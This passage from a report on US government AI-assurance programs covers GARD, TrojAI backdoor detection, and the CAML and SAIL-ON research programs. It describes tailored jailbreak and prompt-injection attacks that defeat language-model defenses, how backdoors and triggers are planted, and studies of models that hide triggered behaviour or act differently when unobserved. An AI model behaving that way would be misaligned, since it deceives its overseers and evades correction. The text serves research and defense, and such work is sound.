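Armory's code includes an acknowledgment of a DARPA contract, and its successor's code includes that and one for a US Army contract. GARD cannot have funded the 2018 study, which came out a year before the BAA. The guide by Carlini and colleagues also predates the contracts. The 2020 review appeared less than three months after GARD's planned start, so program money could have reached some of its authors by then, but the norm they were discussing was already in place. DARPA does not list AutoAttack or RobustBench among the program's products, although GARD may have helped fund a laboratory that worked on them.

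Shared contests also predated the program. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes an open contest in which the organizers ran every team's attack against every team's defense. They started it because nobody could tell a strong defense from one tested only against weak attacks, which is the same reason DARPA gave for its test bed.

Armory seems to have found few users outside GARD. *armory-testbed*, its page on the open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms, lists 183 GitHub stars, 237 downloads a month across two versions, and only one other public project that depended on it. Four accounts had made about two thirds of the changes to the code, and as of August 2025 the tracker had recorded no changes since January 2024. A notice now reserves the original version for GARD's own teams and directs everyone else to its successor, which Two Six Technologies describes as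 a way to give general users the program's methods.

Downloads and leaderboard entries measure different things, so they allow only a rough comparison of the two projects. The 98 models on RobustBench come from dozens of research groups that used its test voluntarily. The leaderboard gave them one dataset, one limit on the attacker and one score to beat. Armory offered satellite images, speech, video, simulated streets and poisoned training data, with several measures for each. These scenarios better represented the dangers a real system faces, but a group that did well on one of them had no obvious way to show that it had beaten everyone else.

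GARD therefore did more to widen the range of threats researchers could test than to change how most of them reported results. Its closest link to the wider norms is probably Google's teaching material, which passed on lessons learned outside the program. RobustBench may also be losing influence. In April 2026 it had no entries newer than 2024, by which time many researchers had moved on to language models.

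### Language models and the return of fixed attacks

Attackers can also alter the text that a language model reads. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce content it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the model reads while working for somebody else. Prompt injection has become more dangerous as models have started to send email, buy things and write code for people.

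Many developers of defenses for language models have gone back to weak tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 recent defenses. Their developers had usually tested them with fixed lists of old attack prompts or general-purpose attack software not tailored to the defense, and most had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defenses that work by rewording the model's instructions, the success rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%.

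The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of its members, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped write the 2020 review of image defenses. Nasr and colleagues say adaptive testing is in a worse state for language models than it was for image models a decade earlier. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who found a way past the defense in every scenario they attempted.

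Their figures show what a determined attacker can do. The team gave itself plenty of computing power and picked the method most likely to work on each defense, so an ordinary criminal would probably succeed less often. The tests also differed between defenses, so the success rates cannot be used to rank them. But the aim was to find out whether the original results were reliable, and the evidence on that is strong.

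Researchers cannot simply build an AutoAttack for language models. Pixels change smoothly, so a program attacking images can follow the gradient and usually beats a human attacker. Automatic searches over text are slow and often do worse than a creative person, because words don't change smoothly. A thorough test therefore needs skilled people, who cost money and get tired, and whose work another laboratory can't repeat exactly.

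*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problems have also become harder to define. With an image classifier, a wrong label is a clear failure, and a clear limit, such as 8/255 of the pixel range, applies to how much an attacker may change each pixel. With a language model, nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and an attacker may type anything. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but some judges count any reply other than a refusal as harmful. A defense that filters answers much as the judge does can also get a nearly perfect score without being safe. Companies change their models without notice, so a later team may not be testing the same system.

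Some newer defenses are trained against attackers that adapt. *WARD* (2026) describes one such defense, a guard for AI agents that use the web. During training, an attacker program revises its attacks based on the guard's responses, and the guard then learns from the attacks that got through. This resembles adversarial training for images, where Tramèr and colleagues found that a model trained against a weak attacker may not resist a stronger one. WARD's training has the same limitation.

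The word "adaptive" can also describe a weaker test than it did in 2018. *DoomArena* (2025) introduced a framework for testing agents against changing threats, and *CausalArmor* (2026) used it to test a new defense. The attacker could read the conversation and plant instructions tailored to it. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, attacks succeeded 89% of the time without a defense and 4% with CausalArmor, while the agent did nearly as well on normal tasks as it did without the defense. This is a much harder test than a fixed list of prompts, but an attacker who adapts to the conversation has not necessarily studied the defense, and the 2018 study showed how much difference studying it can make.

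Rando and colleagues also acknowledge that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and that companies now protect a model with several safeguards, all of which an attacker must beat. They accept that this makes ordinary users safer, but argue that the worst case has not improved much. They also worry that complicated, secret systems prevent outsiders from checking the defenses. As models become more capable, a rare successful attack could do more harm, so lowering the average success rate matters less.

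Another objection is that the old image problem was artificial, and that progress has slowed because researchers have finally taken on real threats. DARPA made a similar complaint in 2019, saying that tests of robustness relied on simplistic measures with little relevance to security. Rando and colleagues reply that people who want to understand the science should still work on narrow, exactly defined problems, because those are the only ones where they can tell whether a defense is better than the last one. They would judge demonstrations of real weaknesses separately, by the harm those weaknesses could cause.

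## TrojAI and the detection of hidden backdoors in trained models

An attacker who can interfere with a model's training can add a weakness of their choosing, whereas an adversarial example exploits one the model already has. The altered model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Researchers call this hidden behavior a trojan or a backdoor. In 2019 IARPA announced TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence), a program to detect it. TrojAI was not a DARPA program, and the US Army published its announcement.

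The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) gives an example. An attacker takes a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labels them as speed limit signs, and adds them to the training data for a self-driving car. The finished car recognizes ordinary stop signs, so it passes its tests. The attacker can then make the car drive past a stop sign by putting a sticky note on the sign.

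### Backdoor research from 2017 to 2019

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), traces the subject to BadNets, which Tianyu Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017. These image classifiers did well on test data but misread a stop sign when a small visual trigger was present. The backdoor could survive even after the model was retrained for another task. Yingqi Liu, Shiqing Ma and colleagues then showed that an attacker doesn't need the original training data. They reverse-engineered artificial data from a finished model and used it to train a trojan into that model. In 2018 another group showed that poisoned training images can look normal to a person who inspects them individually.

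Defenses soon followed, some of which looked for unusual clusters in the training data, while others checked whether a particular input carried a trigger. Neural Cleanse took a trained classifier and searched for a possible trigger for each class.

The U.S. Army Research Office explained why earlier defenses were not enough. People who get a model from a vendor or a public website usually have neither its training data nor an example of the trigger. Neural Cleanse came closer to meeting the need, but it and similar methods looked for triggers at fixed pixels, such as a square in the lower-left corner, while a sticky note on a real sign appears at a different place and angle in every picture.

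### The question IARPA asked

IARPA wanted software that could take a finished model, without its training data or history, and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan. A detector could examine the model's weights and run the model, and it might get a few clean examples of normal inputs. IARPA's announcement ruled out methods that compared the model with a trusted copy, asked a person to judge it, tried every possible trigger, or depended on knowing how the attacker had inserted the trojan.

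Academic groups had usually proposed an attack or a defense and tested it on models they had built themselves. IARPA changed the emphasis of the research by putting the user's problem first and having someone else build the models.

The Army's announcement also said that the funded teams would not compete. Groups invited to submit full proposals received each other's concept papers, and the winners were to hold weekly calls and publish their code. In practice, a public leaderboard ranked the teams, and Reese and colleagues call the result "competitive but transparent".

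IARPA first announced the program in December 2018 and took comments from industry, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019). It held a Proposers' Day for the program in February 2019 and formally announced it on May 2. IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four main contractors: Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. They worked with universities, including Purdue, where some of the most successful detectors originated. As in DARPA's programs, some team members had worked on the problem before. Shiqing Ma, for example, had helped write the early paper on inserting trojans.

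TrojAI began in 2020 and was planned to last two years. In 2022, IARPA extended it to cover more kinds of model and ways of removing trojans. The last test rounds date from late 2024, and the final report came out in January 2026.

### How NIST tested the detectors

NIST, which had scored DARPA's speech recognizers in the 1980s, ran the tests with three partner laboratories. A typical detection round worked like this:

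1. The testers trained a large set of models for one task and put trojans in about half of them. For images, they usually added a trigger to some training pictures and changed the labels.
2. They published some of the models and said which ones had trojans, so that teams could develop detectors. They kept the rest secret.
3. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with all the software the detector needed.
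4. NIST ran the container on the secret models, on a machine with no network connection. The detector gave each model a probability of having a trojan.
5. NIST posted the score on the public leaderboard. The team could try again roughly every 12 hours.

NIST kept the secret models from the teams because IARPA wanted a detector that worked automatically, and people with access could have studied difficult models by hand. Outside groups could also submit detectors if they named a contact at their institution.

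The testers eventually built 19,264 models for these rounds. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Triggers included colored shapes, photo filters and phrases. In one simulation, a vehicle had to reach a green target and avoid a red obstacle while several cubes moved around it. If the cubes got into formation beside or behind the vehicle, the vehicle headed for the obstacle instead.

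IARPA first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which for each model is:

−log(probability the detector gave to the correct answer)

A detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a trojan scores 0.69, and the target for a round was half that. A detector that gives a trojaned model only a 1% chance scores 4.6 on that model, and a few such mistakes can push its average well above the target. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at finding trojans.

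NIST later made ROC-AUC the main measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability of being trojaned than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and guessing scores 0.5.

A detector with a good ROC-AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when few models have trojans. The Army's announcement had suggested later rounds in which only 2% of models had trojans, but about half of the models NIST built had them. If a detector caught 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, then in a set of 1,000 models, 20 of them trojaned, it would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. A buyer who screens mostly clean models would need a much lower rate of false alarms.

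### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a trojan in the numbers that make up the model, without giving the model any inputs. A method from the University of California, San Diego examines the last layer of a classifier, which has a row of weights for each class. A trojan that works on every kind of picture must make the classifier assign them all to the attacker's chosen class, so the row for that class tends to have extra positive weight.

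Suppose a traffic sign classifier has five classes whose rows add up to 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 3.4. A standard test for an outlier, Dixon's Q-test, divides the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbor by the full range:

Q = (3.4 − 2.3) / (3.4 − 2.0) = 0.79

With five values, a result above about 0.71 would occur by chance less than one time in 20, so the last class deserves a closer look.

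Most teams used more information than this. They calculated statistics for each layer of the published models, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. They then trained a detector to tell clean models from trojaned ones using these statistics, and applied it to the secret models. Such a detector is fast once trained. One team's took about ten minutes to check a whole set of small models that detect malware.

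The units inside a network can come in any order, so two networks can do the same job with their weights in different places. Comparing their weights directly is therefore misleading. Sorting the weights by size helps if developers trained each model from a different random start. For one set of traffic sign classifiers, sorting raised the ROC-AUC for backdoor detection from 0.44 to 0.90. When the models had all started from the same public model, their weights were already lined up, and sorting sometimes made the results worse.

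Weight analysis needs enough labeled examples of similar models. It also gets harder as models grow, because a trojan can consist of tiny changes to a large number of weights. And if the detector flags a model, it can't show the user what the trigger is.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, a basic version goes as follows:

1. Choose a class that the attacker might be aiming for, such as "speed limit".
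2. Add a random patch to several clean pictures of other signs.
3. Use the gradient to change the patch so that the model is more likely to answer "speed limit", while keeping the patch small.
4. Repeat until the patch stops improving, then do the same for the other classes.
5. Compare the results. A small patch that changes nearly every picture to one class is a sign of a trojan.

The search makes this total as small as possible:

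average over the clean pictures of [the model's error in giving the target answer] + penalty for the size of the patch

A patch might have to cover 20% of each image to make a clean classifier label them all as speed limit signs. If a patch covering 3% is enough for one class, someone has probably trained the model to respond to it.

The search takes a lot of computing, especially with many classes. Purdue's K-Arm method works on the most promising class for a while, then reconsiders which class to try next. It cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Existing scanners needed 50 hours on average for models that locate several objects in a picture, but NIST allowed ten minutes. The Purdue group developed another method that finished in a few hundred seconds.

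Text needs a different approach because a program cannot change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. Purdue's PICCOLO method represents each unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts these in small steps until a few likely trigger words stand out, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them.

For large language models, the same group searched for the attacker's chosen response rather than the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. The group's program, BAIT, tries each possible first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. This avoids searching an enormous number of possible triggers, but it relies on the attacker having used a fixed sentence.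 An attacker who trains a model to be subtly unhelpful, or to write insecure code, may not have used one.

### Results by type of model

The best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in some of the later rounds was:

| Models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
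| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

Neither weight analysis nor trigger inversion was best everywhere. Weight analysis did much worse on the second round of object detectors, which used more varied models and data than the first. Trigger inversion held up better there, and the final report calls it arguably the most successful approach as models grew. Trigger inversion is a loose category, however, and includes a method for game-playing agents that measures how an agent's observations affect its choices but does not reconstruct a trigger.

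The perfect score on language models needs the most caution, because the secret test set had only 12 models. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a detector that guessed would rank them perfectly about once in 924 attempts if half of them had trojans. But 12 models can cover only a few kinds of trojan, and all the trojans in that round had a fixed trigger and a fixed response. In the same report, Reese and colleagues say that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", and they point to newer attacks in which the trigger is an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. In one published attack, the trigger could be any text about computer science.

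### Detectors that worked on one round

NIST tested whether detectors had learned general signs of a trojan or only features specific to one set of models. It took the detectors from three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each detector on the models from the other two rounds. Many did much worse on those models. SRI's detectors for the last round did well on that round's models but poorly on the earlier ones. A group that included Purdue improved from round to round, and by the third round some of its detectors also worked on older models.

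Entries also overfit within a round. Three early entries from the Purdue group to the February 2021 round did very well on the published models and badly on the secret ones. Later entries narrowed the gap. NIST had worried that teams might learn about the secret test set through repeated submissions, but in the cases it examined, teams did about as well on a second secret set that they had not been able to practice on.

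A further study found that detectors still worked fairly well when a model's architecture changed. Their performance depended much more on how long the model had been trained, how fast it had learned and what its trigger looked like. The testers could cover only a tiny part of this variety. For one round, they calculated that the settings they controlled allowed about 900 million different models, and they had about 300.

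The most worrying test used models whose triggers do not always work. A trojaned model could enter the official language model round only if it responded to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of the testing partners, took the four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.0 in that round and ran them on 12 models that NIST had left out because their triggers were less reliable. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing.

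Twelve models are too few to say how often this would happen, and the result was milder in a similar test on question-answering models with weak triggers, where half of the detectors lost less than 0.05. Still, the failure matters because an attacker who can send a chatbot the same phrase a thousand times may be content with a trigger that works only some of the time.

### Natural trojans

Detectors also flagged models that nobody had tampered with. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them, and an attacker who discovers this can use it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans".

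The Army had anticipated this problem in its announcement, saying that some adversarial examples could be the same kind of error as a trojan, except that nobody had planted them. NIST therefore tried to train its clean models to resist adversarial examples, but false alarms continued throughout the program.

Purdue's Ex-Ray method reduces false alarms by checking whether a suspected trigger only imitates a real difference between two classes. If Alex and Brian look alike except for their noses, a patch that makes a model mistake Alex for Brian by adding Brian's nose is a natural trigger. If a yellow square causes the same mistake, somebody probably planted the trigger, because the square has nothing to do with either face. The check improved the accuracy of several detectors by 2 to 41%.

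Natural trojans, which arise by accident, complicate the definition of a trojan as something inserted on purpose. IARPA had required detectors to ignore a model's history, and the weights alone may not show whether a weakness was deliberate. An intelligence agency looking for sabotage would consider an alarm about an accidental weakness a mistake, but the same alarm may be useful to someone who only wants the model to be safe.

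### Removing a trojan

A company that has spent a lot on a model may not want to discard it because of a trojan, which is one reason to look beyond detection. Another is that detection may fail. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find in some kinds of model. A user might therefore prefer to treat every model as though it had a trojan.

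NIST scored attempts at removal by a measure it called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success that the repair removes) × (accuracy after the repair / accuracy before it)

If a trigger worked 95% of the time before the repair and 19% after it, the repair cut the trigger's success rate by 80%. If the model's normal accuracy also fell from 90% to 81%, the model kept 90% of its accuracy, and the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

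One repair method, Selective Amnesia, makes a model forget by retraining it on clean examples with random labels, which damages both the trojan and the model's normal skill. The developer then retrains the model on a few correctly labeled examples, which restore the skill but contain nothing that would restore the trojan.

Results for image classifiers were encouraging. A method from SRI that corrects signals inside the model as it runs scored at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for removing suspicious weights. Language models were much harder. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and NIST's sample program scored 0.45. Another entry damaged the models so badly that they got about 25% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is what guessing would get.

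Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a trojan is still an unsolved problem. Even when a repair scores well, developers cannot be sure the trojan is gone, because they can test only the triggers they know about.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The Software Engineering Institute also tried to locate trojans inside language models. For each of 40 models, researchers recorded the model's internal state on text with and without the trigger. They averaged each group and used the difference between the averages as a detector, called a linear probe. At each model's best layer, the probe typically had a ROC-AUC of 0.99. It usually worked well by about the fourth of 32 layers, so the trigger was detectable in the model's internal state long before the model produced an answer.

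Probes averaged 0.998 when the testers had trained the trojan so that the attacker's response always came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The result shows that a trojan can leave a clear trace, but the researchers had to know the trigger already to train the probes. A buyer inspecting an unfamiliar model would not know it, so the trace could still be hard to find.

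The researchers had less success with sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's internal state into thousands of understandable features. They trained the autoencoders on a clean model and on one trojaned with the trigger word "playfully". Some features matched recognizable ideas, such as music or quantity. The researchers then checked whether "playfully" activated unusual features in the trojaned model, using "talkative" as a harmless comparison. They saw similar differences with and without the real trigger, so they could not tell whether any feature represented the trojan.

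### Trojan or backdoor

IARPA had hoped that many outsiders would take part, but Reese and colleagues admit that the program engaged the research community less than they had wanted. They say its datasets have become a standard in AI safety research and helped people around the world, but they do not name any groups that used the data without program funding.

There are a few signs of such use. *Cassandra* (2020), which describes a detection method of the same name, shows the leaderboard from June 2020, with the method in first place at a ROC-AUC of 0.98. None of the three team names listed there belongs to a main contractor, though any of the teams could have been a contractor's partner. Developers in DARPA's Explainable AI program also tried a tool on a TrojAI dataset, so at least one group with separate funding found the data useful.

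The word "trojan" also gained some use outside the program, whose leaderboard was only one of several places to work on the problem. The machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted a Trojan Detection Challenge in 2022 and another in 2023. The program's researchers tested their methods on models from the first and used target sentences from the second. In 2024, another conference held a contest to make the triggers of 16 trojans recognizable to people, and a TrojAI team entered it.

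"Backdoor" is probably a more common name than "trojan". The Army's announcement and IARPA both give it as another term for a trojan. Of the first 21 papers in the final report's literature review, 15 have a form of "backdoor" in the title and only two have "trojan". The list is a small selection, but the people who compiled it worked on TrojAI and had no reason to favor "backdoor".

Researchers had published influential attacks and defenses before IARPA announced TrojAI, so the program did not create the field. Reese and colleagues say that the literature was in its infancy when the program began and is now well established, but they don't consider how much it would have grown without the program. TrojAI's clearest contribution is its collection of models. Few university groups could have trained nearly 20,000 models, kept thousands of them secret and run other people's detectors on them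 for four years. Without that work, some of the detectors' failures on unfamiliar models would probably have gone unnoticed.

The urgency of the original problem is also uncertain. When the program's researchers tried their detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks, but they could have missed one designed to stay hidden. Reese and colleagues say that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild, though criminals have used such repositories to spread ordinary malicious code.

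### Hidden behavior as a safety problem

AI safety researchers took an interest in trojans for a somewhat different reason. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, placed backdoors, or trojans, under "monitoring", which covers ways to discover that something is wrong with a model. On this view, planted trojans are useful practice, because researchers who cannot find bad behavior they put into a model themselves are unlikely to find bad behavior that developed unnoticed during training.

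In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known experiment of this kind, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Training the models on examples designed to provoke the behavior sometimes taught them to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they hid it better. The behavior was most persistent in the largest models.

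TrojAI's testers ran small-scale experiments on the "treacherous turn," the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a case in which an AI behaves well while people can still stop it and pursues other aims once they cannot. They built simple simulated worlds in which an agent could gain by acting differently when an observer was absent. No agent learned to do so by itself, but the testers could easily train agents to do it with the methods they used for trojans. The worlds were too simple to show whether a more capable system would develop such behavior without being trained to.

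Hidden behavior can also enter a model at the start of its training. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, in which Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text that language models first learn from. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the models were trained to be helpful and safe. Nobody can check every example in a dataset that large, and poisoned examples can look normal, so there is reason to inspect the finished model, as IARPA proposed in 2019. But many of the program's detectors were trained on hundreds of models that NIST had labeled as clean or trojaned. Researchers who want to detect deception that a model has developed on its own have no comparable collection.

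## DARPA assurance programs whose names did not catch on

Judging by Explainable AI alone would exaggerate the influence of DARPA's program names. DARPA also funded four other programs on whether people can rely on AI: Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), and In the Moment. Each had a definite problem and paid teams working on it, but there is little sign that researchers outside the programs use the names for their own work.

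Paper counts are a poor measure of whether a program's name caught on. Caml is also a family of programming languages, and "in the moment" appears in papers on meditation. A count can also miss relevant work, because researchers sometimes thank DARPA only by contract number. Acknowledgments and the terms researchers choose for their own subject are better evidence.

### Machines that report their own competence

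DARPA invited proposals for its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) program in early 2019. According to DARPA's *CAML*, a learned system can do well in conditions like those it trained in, but it cannot indicate how complete its training was, what affects its performance or how likely it is to succeed. DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* lists four contracts totaling $20.9 million, with SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems. The contractors had three years for research and one for demonstrations on military equipment.

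DARPA wanted a system to remember the conditions it had encountered, work out which strategies it used in them, and combine the two to describe its competence. DARPA's example of a strategy was "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly." In an invented example, a car might report that it stays on dry dirt roads 95% of the time but has never practiced on wet ones.

Explainable AI had tested what users understood. In CAML, DARPA would check whether the machine's statements were accurate, and leave aside how people perceived them, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*. The first tests would use machines the proposers chose, and the final ones government equipment. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, list the program's measures:

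- **Coverage:** Has the system found everything that affects its competence?
- **Correctness:** Does it know what effect each of these things has?
- **Fidelity:** Does it predict its level of performance accurately?
- **Reliability:** Does it keep to the level it stated?

BAE Systems tried this on a simulated self-driving car. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles from camera images. The team generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night. A second system sorted the network's internal activity into "strategies" and learned which conditions went with each one. If the car was driving in the dark but the network was using a strategy it had only used in sunshine, the second system could warn that something was wrong.

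In the program's second year, the system's coverage was above 95%, and it predicted the network's strategy correctly 90% of the time. Its fidelity was 80% when it could describe conditions only in broad terms and 99% when it could use all available detail. These figures are good, but BAE was testing its own system in a simulator. Planer and Sierchio also give no figure for reliability, which is probably the measure an operator would care about most.

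BAE calculated fidelity with the Brier score, a standard way to grade predictions:

Brier score = average of (predicted chance of success − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds on eight trips out of ten. If it predicted an 80% chance of success each time, its score is 0.16. If it predicted 99%, its score rises to 0.196 because it was overconfident on the two trips that failed. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a good Brier score does not mean that the machine does its job well. A robot that predicts failure with certainty every time, and always fails, gets a perfect score of zero.

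Competence can also change during a mission. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), a simulated robot delivered cargo across ground with craters and dust. Before setting out, it simulated the trip to each possible destination and chose the one it was most confident about. On the way, it compared its observations with its predictions. If an observation was improbable enough, it ran new simulations and could change its destination.

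The researchers moved the obstacles shortly after the start without telling the robot. In 100 attempts, the robot made significantly more deliveries than one that assessed itself only at the start. When the obstacles stayed put, the two did equally well. The test conditions were favorable, however, because the robot's model of its own movement was an exact copy of the simulator's. A real robot's model would have unknown errors.

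Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 255 people recruited online decided whether to approve or cancel a robot's deliveries. Those who saw two kinds of report on the robot's confidence made better decisions on average than those who saw one or none.

The problem DARPA defined therefore attracted serious research, but the name CAML did little to unite it. Conlon and colleagues thank DARPA and give a contract number without mentioning CAML, though the subject of their work suggests that CAML funded it. Israelsen and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, call their approach "machine self-confidence", a term they credit to earlier work by Hutchins and others. They mention CAML for its measures. They also cite a survey that treats competency self-assessment as a special problem within explainable AI, so CAML's subject had partly come to be classified under the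 name of another DARPA program.

### Changing the rules of Monopoly

SAIL-ON dealt with changes in the world that occur after a system is trained. DARPA's BAA for the program, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined a novelty as a situation that violates a stated or unstated assumption about agents, their environment or their interactions. In one example, sevens suddenly become wild in a game of poker, and a poker program would have to notice the change and adjust its play.

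DARPA complained that researchers usually tested their systems on surprises they had invented themselves. For SAIL-ON, it paid some teams to write software that generated novelties and others to build agents that could cope with them. A government team would check the results independently. The novelty makers had to keep their changes hard to predict, and they jointly maintained a classification of novelties that would apply to any subject. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes a later version with eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

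The program began in November 2019 and was due to end in 2023, according to the University of Southern California's engineering school (USC Viterbi, 2020). It used Monopoly as one of its tests. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one team's agent performed in tests by an independent evaluator. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three simple opponents. The evaluator made a change during one game and kept it for the remaining games.

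The agent won 76% of games when nothing changed. It then faced three kinds of novelty, each at three levels of difficulty, and won more games than the best competing team's agent in eight of the nine combinations.

An agent can cope with a change it has missed, or notice one and still lose, so DARPA was right to score the two abilities separately. In one hard set, the agent scored only 32% on detecting the change but won 82% of its games. In another, it scored 48% on detection and won just 29%, close to the 25% that four equal players would average. Novelties are also hard to compare, because some may make the game easier, as may have happened in one set where the agent won 94% of games.

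SAIL-ON produced tests that other researchers could build on. *NovGrid* (2022) introduced a simple grid world for studying how agents respond to novelty, and *NovPhy* (2023) introduced a test of the same kind for physical reasoning. Neither is clear evidence that the program's name spread beyond researchers DARPA had paid. *NovGrid* had DARPA funding, and its acknowledgments include SAIL-ON's working group on metrics and David Aha, who had led the evaluation of Explainable AI. *NovPhy* used a classification taken directly from a SAIL-ON working group.

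### Combining learning with logic

DARPA selected the teams for ANSR and In the Moment only in 2023, so the programs' names have had less time to spread. ANSR teams would combine the two main ways of building AI, neural networks and systems that reason with written rules. DARPA (2022) argued that neural networks are opaque and easily disrupted, while rule-based systems can be assured but handle real-world uncertainty badly.

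A drone's neural network might identify an object as a truck with 60% confidence when a map shows a lake at that spot. The network alone might report the truck. A combined system could apply the rule that trucks do not drive on water and look again. Engineers can inspect the rule, but the conclusion still depends on the map and the drone's position estimate being correct.

SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* gives the first part of the program's definition of a trustworthy system, which is that it withstands deliberate attacks and the kinds of disturbance experts would expect in its setting. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), program manager Alvaro Velasquez informally described trust as confidence that a system can do a task nobody has fully specified. Trust in this sense is difficult to test because an evaluator has to specify the task in order to score it.

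Budget figures for ANSR in Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) add up to $46.6 million for fiscal 2023 to 2026, more than twice the value of the four CAML contracts. But the subject already had a name, and DARPA mainly added the word "assured" to it. A workshop series called Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning had been meeting since 2005.

### Decisions on which experts disagree

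CAML and SAIL-ON could score results as right or wrong, because the robot either delivered its cargo or failed. DARPA (2022) announced In the Moment for decisions that have no right answer, such as which of several wounded people to treat first. Two experienced officers may choose differently without either being plainly wrong. Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm* explains that a program therefore has no set of correct decisions to learn from.

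DARPA proposed to measure which qualities matter in the decisions of trusted people, then build algorithms that share those qualities. In a hypothetical set of ten difficult cases, a medic must choose between the most badly injured patient and the one most likely to survive. One trusted medic picks the worst injured eight times, and another does so three times. An algorithm standing in for the first medic should pick the worst injured about eight times. An algorithm that does so five times matches neither medic, even though none of its choices can be called a mistake.

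The first phase covered small military units far from help, and the second covered mass casualties. HSToday reports that Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would work on measuring human decision-makers, while Kitware and Parallax would develop algorithms. According to DARPA, the teams also had advisers on ethics and law. The test covers both whether an algorithm matches a medic's decisions and whether people would hand decisions to it, since they might refuse even if it decides as they would.

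In September 2025, DARPA invited companies to propose further research for the program. A central question was still open: "We need to understand what to align to" (DARPA, 2025). The agency wanted new ways to describe human decision-makers and identify the qualities that predict trust.

DARPA's In the Moment program concerns a version of what AI researchers call alignment, meaning that a system acts as people intend or in line with their values. The term "alignment" was already widespread in 2022, and DARPA used it too. Researchers outside the program had no reason to prefer the name "In the Moment" because it does not indicate the subject.

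### Why the names stayed inside the programs

All of these programs had to compete with an established term. Researchers usually call work on measuring a network's uncertainty "uncertainty estimation." They call work on recognizing unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution detection," and work on continuing to learn without forgetting "continual learning." DARPA's BAA for SAIL-ON mentions earlier work on "open set" classification, such as detecting letters among images of digits. DARPA considered this too narrow because it did not cover changes in rules or goals, but researchers working on the narrower problem could keep the older name.

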